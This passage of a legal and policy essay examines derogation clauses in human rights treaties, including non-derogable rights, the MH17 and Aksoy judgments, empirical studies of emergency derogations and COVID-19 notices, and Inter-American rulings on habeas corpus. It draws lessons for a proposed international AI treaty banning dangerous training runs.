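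Some treaties rule out derogation from only part of an article. Under the ICCPR and the ECHR, a government can never hold people in slavery, but it may derogate from the ban on forced labour in the same article. The American Convention allows no derogation from either ban.

Later protocols, which states may join separately, have added to the European list. Protocol No. 6 (1983) abolished the death penalty in peacetime but let states keep it for acts committed in war. Protocol No. 13 (2002) abolished it in war too. Protocol No. 7 (1984) added a rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. As the European Court of Human Rights notes in its guide, no state can derogate from these rules once it has accepted them. The ICCPR's optional protocol on the death penalty works in much the same way.

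A state that has joined more than one treaty effectively has to respect the longest list of duties that can't be suspended, because its emergency measures must be consistent with its other international duties. While Ukraine's derogation from the European Convention on Human Rights covered freedom of religion, for example, the ICCPR still protected Ukrainian believers.

Some other treaties have no list. The Convention against Torture doesn't need one, since it allows no emergency to justify torture. The European Social Charter, which covers rights such as fair pay and social security, allows derogation from any of its articles. The African Charter doesn't mention derogation, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has interpreted this to mean that a state can't suspend any part of it.

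The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has no suspension clause either, and according to the International Law Association, its drafting records don't show whether anybody considered one. Lawyers still disagree about why it was left out. The Covenant's supervisory committee maintains that states must always meet the core of each right. An AI treaty with no provision for war would lead to the same kind of argument, probably when the parties were least willing to settle it.

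### Where the lists came from

The three clauses share a model that was nearly finished by June 1949 in the UN Commission on Human Rights, where government delegates negotiated the future ICCPR. European officials borrowed it a year later, and the delegates who finished the American Convention in San José, Costa Rica, used it in 1969.

The lists differ partly because the treaties contain different rights. The ECHR of 1950 had no right to recognition as a person before the law and no ban on imprisonment for debt, so its drafters could not have put either on its list. European states added a debt rule in Protocol No. 4 in 1963 but left it open to derogation. Missing rights do not explain why the drafters left religion off the list, because the ECHR protected it from the start in Article 9.

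### Two reasons for protecting a duty

The UN Human Rights Committee explained the ICCPR's list of articles that can never be suspended in a 2001 general comment, 35 years after the treaty was adopted. The Committee gave two reasons for protecting an article, and the reason varies by article.

Some articles reflect peremptory norms, which are rules of international law so basic that any treaty conflicting with them is void. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as a norm "from which no derogation is permitted". "Derogation" here means states agreeing among themselves to set a rule aside, as two governments would if they signed a treaty to trade in slaves, rather than one state suspending it in an emergency. The Committee gives the right to life and the ban on torture as examples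 of listed articles that reflect peremptory norms.

Few rules are peremptory beyond dispute. The International Law Association names the bans on genocide, torture, slavery and severe racial discrimination, the right of peoples to self-determination, and the minimum protections that the Geneva Conventions give to people caught up in civil wars. In 1984 it suggested that all four protections common to the human rights treaties also qualified. But a place on a treaty's list of duties that can't be suspended is only evidence that a norm is peremptory. A lawyer must also show that the norm belongs to general international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

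Other articles are on the list because, in the Committee's view, suspending them can never become necessary. Its clearest example is Article 11, which forbids imprisoning people merely because they cannot fulfil a contract. A government facing invasion may need to ration fuel, requisition lorries or detain saboteurs, but it gains nothing by jailing a shopkeeper who can't pay a supplier. The government can still imprison fraudsters, because the article covers only inability to pay.

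Listing a duty such as the ban on jailing debtors settles in advance that no emergency can suspend it. The ban hardly needs listing, since a government may take only the emergency measures that the situation strictly requires, and jailing debtors would fail that test anyway. But once the duty is listed, a government cannot argue that its own emergency is the exception, and judges who usually defer to governments on what an emergency requires never have to consider the argument.

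A duty is much harder to protect when governments believe that breaking it would help them. Only the list of duties that can never be suspended ruled out the argument that Britain's interrogation methods in Northern Ireland were justified because they were useful. A ban on dangerous training runs would need the same protection, since a government at war could easily believe that a larger AI model would help it win.

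The Committee's two reasons fit the ICCPR better than they fit the American Convention. Article 7 of the American Convention bans jailing people for debt, but states may suspend that ban in an emergency, even if they would never need to. The Convention does not allow suspension of the right to take part in government, which fits neither reason well. Few lawyers would call that right a peremptory norm, and a country under bombardment might have good grounds for postponing an election.

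The most likely explanation is political. The International Law Association notes that governments have often used emergencies to purge opponents and reorder the state undemocratically. Latin America had seen many coups by 1969, and delegates with that history may have wanted to protect the right that a military government would suspend first. If so, a list of protected rights can also reflect the abuses its drafters most fear, regardless of what an emergency might require.

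### A protected right can still have limits

The Committee also gives religious freedom as an example of a right that no emergency requires a state to suspend. This is less obvious than the debt example, and Ukraine evidently disagreed in 2022. The Committee's claim is easier to accept because Article 18 of the ICCPR already lets governments limit how people practise their religion, though never what they believe, if the law provides for the limit and it is necessary for public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights of others.

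Suppose a city under nightly air attack closes its churches, mosques and cinemas after dark. The government could defend closing the cinemas by derogating from freedom of assembly. But it would have to show that closing the churches and mosques was necessary for public safety, as it would after an earthquake in peacetime. Article 18 does not list national security as a ground for restricting worship, so a government could not ban a congregation's services simply by calling its members disloyal.

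"Non-derogable" means only that an emergency gives the government no additional power to restrict the right. How much the right protects depends on the wording of its own article. The ban on torture has no limitation clause, so no purpose can justify torture in peace or war. A drafter could quietly weaken a duty by leaving it on the non-derogable list and writing a broad limitation into it.

### The wartime exception to the right to life

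A treaty that forbade all killing could not bind an army in battle. The ICCPR and the American Convention avoid this problem by forbidding a state only to take life "arbitrarily". In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the laws of war determine which killings in battle are arbitrary. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in accordance with those laws does not breach the ICCPR, so his government does not need to suspend the right to life.

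The ECHR's drafters chose stricter wording. Article 2 permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot or insurrection. The laws of war are more permissive. They allow a soldier to shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, which would be hard to justify on any of those grounds. The drafters therefore wrote an exception into the derogation clause, which forbids derogation from the right to life "except in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". Leaving the right to life off the list of non-derogable rights would have exposed civilians and prisoners as well.

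For decades the exception had little practical importance. According to Gioia's *International Humanitarian Law Questions before the European Court of Human Rights*, lawyers commonly assumed the ECHR would apply mainly in peacetime. Until 1989, most Council of Europe members were western European states that either were not at war or had fought their wars before ratifying the convention.

The European Court of Human Rights came closest to applying the exception in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. Part of the case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. In July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist-held territory in eastern Ukraine shot it down, killing all 298 people on board. Russia had supplied the missile and its launcher. It had not derogated from the ECHR and took no part in this stage of the proceedings.

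The judges held, as a general principle, that the laws of war help them interpret the ECHR but never completely replace it, even during a war between states. They also acknowledged that an attack could comply with the laws of war and still breach Article 2, and that without a derogation the Court might be unable to reconcile the two sets of rules.

To find out whether MH17 presented such a conflict, the judges first asked whether the attack was lawful under the laws of war. They accepted a Dutch criminal court's finding that the crew fired deliberately, probably thinking that the airliner was a military aircraft. They then considered whether the crew had done everything feasible to check what the aircraft was. A Buk launcher operating alone can recognise only its own side's military aircraft as friendly, so its radar marks every other aircraft, including an airliner, as an enemy. Russia offered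 no evidence that anyone had checked by other means, and the judges inferred that nobody had.

The attack therefore broke two rules of the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to take precautions to spare civilians. Since the downing of the aircraft "cannot constitute a lawful act of war", in the Court's words, the laws of war and human rights law did not conflict. None of the three purposes for which Article 2 permits lethal force applied either, and the Court held Russia responsible for violating the right to life.

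The Court avoided the harder question of killings that the laws of war permit. Nakashidze (2025) points out in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore* that the Court examined only Russian attacks that Ukraine said were unlawful under the laws of war. The judges wrote that the question of how Article 2 applies to lawful killings when a state has not derogated "does not therefore arise for consideration".

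The question matters for the defender too. The Human Rights Law Centre, which intervened in the case, told the Court that no state has ever derogated from Article 2 under the war exception. That includes Ukraine, whose soldiers have been killing Russian soldiers on Ukrainian territory for years. If someone challenged one of those deaths before the Court, Ukraine could argue that its troops were defending people from unlawful violence, but it would have to show that the force was "absolutely necessary", which is not the standard any army fights by.

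The Centre suggested that the Court could solve this by treating the exception as automatic, just as it had read wartime detention into Article 5 in *Hassan*. As in *Hassan*, states at war would then not have to notify anyone. The Centre admitted that one could read the text of Article 15 as requiring a formal derogation.

It is also unclear whether "lawful" refers only to how an army fights or also to whether its government had any right to go to war. On the broader reading, an aggressor could never commit a lawful act of war, and every enemy soldier it killed would be the victim of a human rights violation. The Centre advised against this reading because the Court would have to decide who started each war. The judges did not decide the point, since neither Ukraine nor the Netherlands had raised it.

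Nakashidze believes the judgment shows that the Court is now ready to apply the laws of war directly if a state derogates from Article 2. He contrasts it with the Georgian case of 2021, in which the Court said that the laws of war predominantly governed active fighting and that it would need a further legal basis to judge such fighting, a requirement it dropped in 2025. The MH17 reasoning supports his view that the Court has changed its approach. His prediction about future derogations is less secure, because it depends on a passing remark in a paragraph explaining why the judges did not need to decide. Russia's absence also made their task easier, since nobody contested Ukraine's claim that the attacks were unlawful.

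### What the Committee added to the list

European states lengthened their list by negotiating protocols. The UN Human Rights Committee lengthened the ICCPR's list by interpretation. In its general comment of 2001, it declared that no emergency permits a state to take hostages, abduct people or hold them in unacknowledged detention, meaning that the authorities deny having them. None of these bans is among the seven protected articles. The Committee gave the same status to several other duties:

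- treating all detainees humanely
- respecting certain elements of minority rights
- not deporting or forcibly moving people from places where they lawfully live, unless international law permits it
- not engaging in propaganda for war or inciting hatred

It also argued that states must preserve some court procedures because the listed rights depend on them.

The Committee based several of these additions on general international law, which it said makes the bans on hostage-taking and unacknowledged detention absolute. It also reasoned from criminal law that a government cannot use Article 4 to excuse conduct for which its officials could be tried for a crime against humanity. For example, a government may derogate from freedom of movement to evacuate a threatened city, but not to expel an ethnic group from the region.

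A government could reasonably object that the Committee has rewritten what states agreed. The negotiators put seven articles on the list and left out Article 9, on liberty, and Article 10, on the treatment of detainees, though they could have included both. The American Convention's drafters put humane treatment of detainees in the same article as the ban on torture and protected the whole article. The ICCPR has an amendment procedure for states that change their minds. If a committee of eighteen experts can add to the list, a state that joins the treaty can't know which duties it is promising never to suspend.

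The Committee's decisions on individual complaints do little to answer this. The International Law Association describes their reasoning as "usually apodictic", meaning that the Committee asserts its conclusion without arguing for it. In two cases against Nepal, decided in 2011 and 2012, the Committee insisted that a state must provide remedies even in an emergency, and in the first it added that the duty to treat detainees humanely could not be suspended either. The Association found that such decisions do no more than cite the general comment, the document a critic would be disputing.

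The objection fails for hostage-taking, however. Article 4 itself rules out emergency measures that breach a state's other international duties, and the Geneva Conventions, which nearly every state has joined, forbid hostage-taking even in civil wars. A government that took hostages while claiming a derogation would therefore break Article 4 as the negotiators wrote it, without any addition to its list of duties that can never be suspended. It would also struggle to show that the emergency strictly required taking hostages.

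Unacknowledged detention is less clear-cut, but states have since moved towards the Committee's position. In 2006 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against enforced disappearance, which covers secret arrests by the state and does not accept any emergency as a justification. The convention binds only the states that join it, but its adoption makes it harder to argue that the Committee invented the rule.

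The objection has more force against the other additions. The Committee defends including the humane treatment of detainees by citing the preamble's reference to human dignity and the right's close connection with the ban on torture. Both are good reasons for states to protect the right, but they don't show that states had already done so. The Committee says only that minority rights include "elements" that states must always respect, and a government drafting emergency laws would have trouble working out which ones.

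States negotiating an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by specifying in the text whether its supervisory body may add to the duties that can never be suspended. They would probably want to settle this, since the MIRI draft already lets its technical body lower the FLOP thresholds, and each reduction would bring more training runs under the ban.

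## Do governments respect the protected list in emergencies?

Political scientists have tested whether governments that formally suspend some treaty rights in an emergency, known as derogation, still respect the protected ones. They found that abuse measurably increases during derogations in autocracies, including violations of protected rights, but not in democracies. It is hard to tell what effect the clause itself has, because most governments facing an emergency never file a notice of derogation, and those that do are unusual.

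### Who sends a notice?

Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, gathered notices of derogation under the ICCPR, the ECHR and the American Convention through 2008, though for the American Convention they found only those from 2001 onwards. They counted 586 notices from 33 states. Peru sent 264 of them, because its constitution limits a state of emergency to sixty days and the government sent a new notice with each renewal. To keep Peru from dominating the results, they looked only at whether a state had a derogation in force in a given year.

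To identify governments that could have derogated but did not, the study's assistants read the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1976 to 2007 and recorded every serious emergency, whether or not the government had declared one. From 1977 on, they found 1,193 cases of a treaty party facing an emergency in a particular year. Only about 20 per cent of the eligible states derogated.

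Stable democracies were the most likely to derogate in an emergency, with about 2.5 times the odds of other governments after adjustment for the level of violence, population, income, aid and trade. Countries whose courts could rule on the executive's actions had about twice the odds of countries without such courts. Democracy seems to have mattered mainly where such courts existed. Stable democracies without them had about a seventh of the odds of those with them, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues could not distinguish their behaviour from that of less democratic states with equally weak courts.

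They explain the pattern by domestic politics. A government that has to answer to voters and judges wants time to deal with the crisis, and a notice supports its claim that the restrictions are necessary, temporary and lawful. Critics can also hold the government to the notice. If it announces that it is restricting assembly in one region for twelve months, a judge can ask why the police are breaking up meetings elsewhere or in the fourteenth month. A government that nobody can remove or overrule gains little from a notice, which might draw attention to abuses it would rather hide. The researchers found no sign that dependence on American or European aid and trade made a difference.

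Most suspension notices were more informative than the UN Human Rights Committee's complaints suggest. On average, 89 per cent identified the rights suspended and 86 per cent gave an expected duration. Stable democracies provided each of these details somewhat more often than other states.

The theory explains long emergencies less well, because voters and judges should eventually stop believing that a measure is temporary. Five stable democracies with strong courts still derogated for five or more years in a row: Colombia, Israel, Turkey, Venezuela and the United Kingdom. Israel's derogation from the ICCPR dates from 1991. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that such countries derogated for long periods only when political violence was extreme, and that some narrowed their derogations over time. For example, Turkey suspended several rights in ten south-eastern provinces in August 1990. It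 lifted the restrictions in some provinces early the next year, and by May 1992 its derogation covered only one right. But several of these long derogations applied mainly to foreigners, border areas or regions where a minority lived, so most voters had little personal reason to object.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues conclude that fears about derogation "have been overstated", based on which governments send notices and what they write in them. The study does not measure torture, killing or any other abuse during a derogation. Its findings are good evidence that many governments take the procedure seriously, but they don't show that governments respect the protected rights.

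### What happens to the protected rights?

*Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (Neumayer 2013) examines whether governments violated rights more during notified derogations from the ICCPR, using a global sample from 1981 to 2008. If the treaty works as intended, governments should restrict rights such as free movement more in those periods, but should not commit more torture or unlawful killing.

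The results depended on the type of government. Autocracies violated both kinds of rights more during derogations. Anocracies, which mix democratic and autocratic features, increased their violations of some rights of each kind. Democracies showed no statistically significant change. Neumayer concludes that the ICCPR fails to safeguard the protected rights in the countries where people most need it to.

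The result for democracies is a little odd, because they showed no significant change even in the rights they were entitled to restrict. Their emergency restrictions may have been narrow, or national human rights indicators may be too coarse to detect a curfew in one province. Indicators that coarse could also miss a modest rise in the mistreatment of prisoners.

Richards and Clay (2012), in *An Umbrella With Holes*, reached a similarly bleak conclusion with a different method. They studied seven non-derogable rights in 195 countries from 1996 to 2004, using their own measures of when each country was under a state of emergency. They called the protection of these rights during declared emergencies "anemic, at best", and questioned whether the category of non-derogable rights was useful at all. Because they started from emergencies declared at home, their study covers governments that declared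 one without notifying anyone abroad. It also includes some countries that had not joined the ICCPR, which has only 173 parties even today, so it tests how governments worldwide treat these rights in emergencies more than it tests the treaty.

### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Suppose a government notifies the United Nations of a derogation in the month a rebellion begins, and cases of torture double over the following year. The notice may have encouraged officials to think that the normal rules no longer applied. But soldiers fighting a rebellion often mistreat prisoners, and these soldiers might have done the same without the notice. Comparing the country before and after the notice can't show which explanation is right.

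A researcher could instead compare this country with another that faced a rebellion but sent no notice. That removes some of the effect of the rebellion but introduces a different bias. The government that notified probably had stronger courts, as Hafner-Burton and colleagues found, and those courts might have restrained its soldiers even without the notice. It may also have had a freer press, which would expose more of its abuses and make its record look worse than a more secretive government's. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because the governments that chose to notify already differed from the rest in ways that also affect abuse. Researchers can adjust for the level of violence and the type of government, but not for everything that influenced the decision to notify.

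Hafner-Burton and colleagues checked their results for a related problem by matching similar cases and, separately, by modelling how countries come to be in an emergency. Their main findings held up, although they caution that such models depend heavily on assumptions. These checks make it more credible that courts and elections influence which countries notify, but they don't test whether notifying reduces abuse.

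Selection is less of a problem for Neumayer's finding about autocracies. If an autocracy tortures more people during a derogation, it has broken the treaty, whether the notice, the rebellion or both caused the increase. His figures show that the list failed to prevent an increase, but not whether the increase would have been larger without it.

### Emergencies without a notice

The International Law Association distinguishes between emergencies that governments declare and notify under a treaty, those they declare only at home, and those they never formally declare. Researchers who study only treaty notices therefore miss much of what governments do in a crisis.

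In Europe, derogation notices remained rare even during a wave of terrorism. Jihadist attacks killed 135 people in the European Union in 2016, but in 2018 only Turkey and Ukraine had derogations from the ECHR in force, and neither had derogated because of these attacks. Fenwick and Fenwick (2019), in *The Role of Derogations from the ECHR*, suggest that Britain's defeat over the detention of foreign suspects made other governments wary of derogating. A few governments seem to have managed within the ordinary rules, and Fenwick and Fenwick believe a state deserves credit for doing so when it could have derogated. They also describe attempts to get round the convention, such as stripping suspects of their citizenship. The absence of a notice can therefore mean that a government is being careful, or that it is avoiding the convention less openly.

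The COVID-19 pandemic provided a much larger test, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few weeks. Guatemala was the first to notify the UN, on 10 March 2020, that it would restrict movement, assembly and demonstrations. *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19* (Comstock 2026) counted 102 notices under the ICCPR from 23 states between January 2020 and February 2021. The treaty had 173 parties, so only about one in eight derogated. *Pandemic Pass?* (Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss 2024) also found 23 states but listed 92 notices over a slightly longer period, so the total evidently depends on how notices are counted. It also reports that more than 100 countries declared emergencies, which means that most governments that did so never notified the UN.

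Many governments that sent no notice of derogation may not have needed to send one, since a short, well-justified lockdown might count as an ordinary limitation on movement and assembly. Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether governments should derogate. But many restrictions went further than public health could justify. The New Statesman reported that the International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance, an intergovernmental organisation, found that 61 per cent of countries had adopted measures that were illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary. Even if that estimate is much too high, far more governments overstepped the limits than sent notices.

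Some also violated protected rights. Angola, which was not among the 23, used soldiers and police to enforce its lockdown, and early in the pandemic police killed at least seven people, most of them children. No derogation could have excused those deaths. But because Angola filed no notice, other parties had no official statement of what it was restricting or for how long.

The pandemic also weakened the idea that strong democracies are the typical derogators. Guatemala and Peru sent more than a third of the notices listed in *Pandemic Pass?*, while the Nordic countries, which usually join human rights treaties readily, sent none. Comstock applied a statistical model similar to the one from 2011 to about 70,000 observations, one per country per day. Countries that had derogated before the pandemic were about twice as likely to do so again. Countries with weaker political rights were less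 likely to derogate, in line with the older finding, but those with weaker civil liberties were more likely to. The rule of law had no statistically significant effect.

Global deaths and the activity of the World Health Organization (WHO) predicted whether a state would derogate, but the number of cases and deaths within the state did not. When the WHO issued a public statement or guidance, the chance that a state would derogate rose by about 30 per cent. Comstock infers that governments relied on the WHO to judge the danger. That is plausible, and Guatemala's notice did mention the WHO's declaration of an international emergency. But the WHO's activity on any given day was the same for every country, so it could help explain when states derogated but not why Peru did and Norway didn't. The WHO and national governments may also have been reacting independently to the same news. Comstock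 found no clear link between public confidence in the WHO and derogation, and only 35 per cent of people in Guatemala had confidence in it.

### Did the pandemic notices make a difference?

Chaudhry, Comstock and Heiss studied 139 countries from 11 March 2020 to the end of June 2021, comparing those that had derogated with those that had not. They used weekly records of lockdown rules from the University of Oxford and quarterly ratings of abuse from the Varieties of Democracy project, a research group that measures the quality of democracy. The table gives the probabilities their models predict for a typical country.

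| Outcome | With a derogation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on gatherings | Nearly 100% | 89–91% |
| Restrictions on movement within the country, March 2020 | Nearly 100% | 66% |
| Restrictions on movement within the country, June 2021 | 54% | 18% |
| No problem with time limits on emergency measures | 86–89% | 66% |
| Moderate problem with time limits | 11–13% | 32–37% |

Governments that derogated restricted rights more than those that did not, as their notices had said they would. They were also considerably more likely to set an end date for their measures. The average derogation with a stated limit lasted 41 days, although fifteen states renewed theirs. The best evidence that a derogation clause works as its drafters hoped concerns how long the measures last.

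*Pandemic Pass?* found no measurable difference in violations of non-derogable rights between states that derogated and those that did not, although its abstract claims that derogating states did not violate these rights. Derogating states were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to avoid discriminatory measures, but this small advantage had disappeared by June 2021. Sending a notice of derogation did not seem to prevent abusive enforcement either. The paper suggests this is because foreign ministries send the notices, while police officers, who know little about the treaty, enforce the rules. Derogating may also attract observers, who then record more abuse.

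They say their findings are descriptive and do not establish cause. A government that already planned short, limited measures would have found it easy to send a notice, so its better record on time limits may reflect the plan rather than the notice. The ratings of abuse also cover only five quarters, too few to track changes within each country reliably.

*Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), by the same three researchers, is more optimistic. States at high risk of democratic backsliding, where governments were weakening checks on their own power, were more likely than others to derogate. Those that did were less likely to adopt abusive and discriminatory policies than those that did not, although derogating did not always protect people from abuse or keep the media free. The index used to identify backsliding is based on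 human rights violations during the pandemic, so it is difficult to separate backsliding from abuse. Governments undermining democracy at home still cared enough about appearances to notify the UN, which is the more interesting finding.

### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador sent five notices under the ICCPR during the pandemic. Its next emergency has lasted much longer. Gangs killed more than eighty people over a weekend in March 2022, and on 27 March the Legislative Assembly declared a thirty-day state of exception, which it has renewed every month since.

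The original decree suspended detainees' right to a lawyer and their right to be told the reason for their arrest. It also extended the time the authorities could hold people before bringing them to a judge from 72 hours to fifteen days. By March 2025 the authorities had arrested about 85,000 people, more than one per cent of the population. President Nayib Bukele acknowledged in late 2024 that some were innocent and said about 8,000 had been released. Salvadoran human rights groups have counted more than 350 deaths in custody and collected many accounts of beatings and denial of medical care.

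If the emergency was genuine, a derogation from the American Convention could have covered some of the early arrests, but not the beatings or the denial of medical care. The Inter-American Court concluded in 1987 that governments also cannot suspend habeas corpus, the procedure by which a detainee asks a judge to decide whether the detention is lawful. In practice, this protection does little for prisoners if the courts don't answer their petitions.

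The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors the American Convention on Human Rights, published a report on El Salvador's emergency in September 2024. It acknowledged that security had greatly improved, but described widespread arbitrary arrests and abuse in custody and called on the government to restore the suspended rights. The government's own figures show 114 homicides in 2024, compared with more than 6,600 in 2015, which makes it hard to argue that gangs still threatened the security of the state. The Legislative Assembly kept renewing the emergency, which is popular with voters.

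That popularity is a problem for Hafner-Burton and colleagues' theory. They expected voters to lose patience with an emergency that went on too long, but many Salvadorans credit this one with making their streets safe. The courts have not restrained the government either. In May 2021, less than a year before the emergency began, the Assembly dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber and replaced them. The thirty-day limit has had little effect because the Assembly has always extended the emergency.

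### Restraint or cover?

Supporters of derogation clauses argue that they keep governments inside the treaty and make clear what remains forbidden. Critics reply that the clauses let governments present abuse as lawful. There is evidence for both views, but it comes from different countries.

The supporters' case is strongest for democracies with independent courts. These governments derogate more often than others, most of them say which rights they are suspending, and their human rights records do not measurably worsen during derogations. In the early 1990s, Turkey also used derogation notices to restore rights in stages. During the pandemic, states that derogated tended to set time limits. None of this proves that the clause caused the good behaviour, since such governments might have behaved much the same without it.

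The critics are right that the protected list does little for people living under autocracies, but their argument that the derogation clause is to blame for the abuse is weaker. If derogation notices gave repressive governments useful cover, those governments would send them eagerly, and most don't send them. Angola's police opened fire without a derogation. El Salvador's emergency rests on a domestic decree and a compliant legislature, and the government would probably have made the same arrests if the American Convention had no derogation clause.

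The protected list therefore seems to work mainly where somebody inside the country can enforce it. A prisoner's family may learn of his torture and take the case to a judge or a newspaper. A forbidden training run leaves no such victim, so an AI treaty that put a training ban on its protected list would need someone else to enforce the ban, most likely the other parties.

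## Can a ban hold when the duties that protect it are suspended?

A government can leave the ban on torture formally in force but make it worthless by keeping prisoners away from judges. The delegates who wrote the American Convention on Human Rights tried to close this gap. Its derogation clause, Article 27, lists rights that states may not suspend and also protects "the judicial guarantees essential for the protection of such rights". The article does not specify those guarantees, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights identified them in 1987 in two advisory opinions, which answer general legal questions instead of deciding a dispute.

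### Why habeas corpus survives an emergency

In October 1986, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked the first question, which was whether habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a detention before a judge, is one of the guarantees that Article 27 of the Convention protects. Habeas corpus appears in Article 7, on personal liberty, which is not on the protected list. Some governments had concluded that they could suspend the procedure along with liberty itself. The Commission reported that some held detainees for as long as fifteen days without any contact with the outside world.

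The Inter-American Court of Human Rights replied on 30 January 1987 in Advisory Opinion OC-8/87. The judges accepted that suspending some rights may be the only way to deal with an emergency. Article 27 doesn't tie the guarantees to any numbered article, so Article 7's absence from the list did not settle the matter. The judges therefore had to examine what each remedy does.

A remedy counted as "essential" if it ordinarily protects a right the treaty lists as non-suspendable, and if denying it would endanger that right. Which remedies are essential therefore depends on the right. A prisoner at risk of torture needs a different remedy from a person whose name an official refuses to register. The remedy also had to be "judicial", which required an independent and impartial court with the power to rule on whether emergency measures were lawful, so a panel of army officers reviewing the army's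 own arrests would not qualify.

Habeas corpus met both tests. Before a judge can decide whether a detention is lawful, the authorities have to admit that they are holding the prisoner and bring him to court. The judge can then see that he is alive and whether he is injured. So although the procedure was designed to protect the right to liberty, which a state may suspend, it also protects the rights to life and bodily integrity, which must stay in force. The judges also drew on recent Latin American history. The Commission's president had told them that thousands of forced disappearances could have been avoided if habeas corpus had worked and judges had gone to the places of detention.

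The judges gave a second reason, which applies even where a state has validly suspended the right to liberty. Emergency detention has legal limits, such as the period the decree allows, and a court must be able to check that the state obeys them. The judges quoted a Buenos Aires court that granted a writ of habeas corpus in 1977, under military rule, and rejected the argument that only the president could examine such cases.

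The judges held unanimously that a state may never suspend habeas corpus or amparo. Amparo is a simple and quick court remedy, common in Latin America, for violations of any fundamental right. A national constitution that allows a government to suspend either remedy is incompatible with the Convention.

### A remedy that works only on paper

Uruguay, which had returned to civilian rule in 1985, asked more broadly which guarantees are essential and how Article 27 relates to the Convention's articles on judicial protection and fair trial. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights answered in October 1987 in *Judicial Guarantees in States of Emergency* (OC-9/87).

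The judges' main addition was that a remedy must be "truly effective" in establishing whether a violation has occurred and in providing redress, and that existing in law is not enough. A remedy fails this test if the courts lack independence, can't enforce their judgments or delay without good reason, or if the victim can't reach them. By that standard, habeas corpus in El Salvador fails wherever judges leave petitions unanswered.

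The judges then added the basic requirements of a fair hearing to the protected guarantees, because a hearing before a biased tribunal would not count as a judicial guarantee at all. They declined to write a complete list, which they thought "neither possible nor advisable", and held that the protected guarantees include three things:

- habeas corpus, amparo and any other effective court remedy for the listed rights
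- court procedures that national law provides, that belong to representative democracy and that the listed rights depend on
- due process in all of these proceedings

A government might object that it cannot know in advance what an open-ended category covers. This objection is weaker under the American Convention than against the UN Human Rights Committee's additions to the ICCPR's list, because the states that joined the Convention had accepted an open-ended phrase that left judges to decide what was essential.

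### The same result without the clause

Article 4 of the ICCPR does not mention judicial guarantees, but the UN Human Rights Committee concluded in its 2001 general comment that a state must still provide an effective remedy in an emergency, though it may adjust how its courts work. Article 2 requires states to provide a remedy for every violation, and the Committee called this duty "inherent in the Covenant as a whole".

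The Committee next argues, much like the Inter-American argument, that a state may not use a permitted derogation to get around a protected right. For example, the protected list includes the right to life but not the right to a fair trial. A government that suspended fair trials and then executed people after unfair ones would be suspending part of the right to life. Any trial that leads to a death sentence must therefore meet all the ordinary fair-trial rules, whatever the emergency. By the same reasoning, a derogation may not diminish a detainee's right to have a court decide without delay whether the detention is lawful.

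The text gives critics some support. OC-8/87 describes the American Convention as the first international human rights treaty to protect essential judicial guarantees from suspension. If its negotiators thought they needed a special phrase to do this, the ICCPR's negotiators, who finished three years earlier, arguably left the guarantees open to derogation by omitting one. The Committee's best answer is that a right no one can enforce during an emergency gives little protection when people most need it, and the ICCPR's negotiators probably did not want that result. Still, an AI treaty that depended on this kind of inference would invite the same dispute during a war.

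### Fourteen days without a judge

The ECHR's derogation clause doesn't mention judicial guarantees. The European Court of Human Rights' *Aksoy v. Turkey* (1996) shows what can happen when a state suspends them. In late November 1992, police in south-eastern Turkey arrested Zeki Aksoy, a metalworker, on suspicion of helping the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group. They held him for at least fourteen days without bringing him before a judge. Turkish law allowed up to thirty days in the emergency region, and Turkey was derogating from Article 5 of the ECHR, which protects the right to liberty.

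According to Aksoy, the police stripped him, tied his hands behind his back and hung him by his arms. A doctor who saw him in custody wrote a single sentence saying that he bore no traces of violence. Five days after his release, a hospital diagnosed paralysis in both arms. The government offered no other explanation for the injury, and the Court concluded that the police had tortured him.

On the derogation, the Court accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency in the region, but not that the emergency required the police to hold a suspect for fourteen days without access to a judge. In *Brannigan and McBride* it had allowed such detention for up to seven days in Northern Ireland, but detainees there could use habeas corpus, see a doctor and, after 48 hours, consult a solicitor. Aksoy had no access to a lawyer, doctor, relative or friend, which left him "completely at the mercy of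 those holding him".

An earlier hearing might not have prevented the torture. Aksoy said it was worst on his third and fourth days in detention, so even the seven-day limit used in Northern Ireland would have brought him to a judge too late. But the judge would have seen a man who could not move his arms, and the police would have known in advance that a judge would see him. Aksoy's lawyers argued that the police kept him in custody after the torture so that his injuries could heal.

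The court also acknowledged that torture is extremely difficult to prove when the victim has been cut off from everyone who could help collect evidence. Aksoy's case succeeded because his injuries outlasted his detention and a hospital recorded them. Most arms control violations leave no comparable witness, and no court can order a state to let inspectors back in. Two recent cases show how well a limit on weapons holds after the checks stop.

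### Russia keeps the limits and drops the checks

New START was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It entered into force in February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

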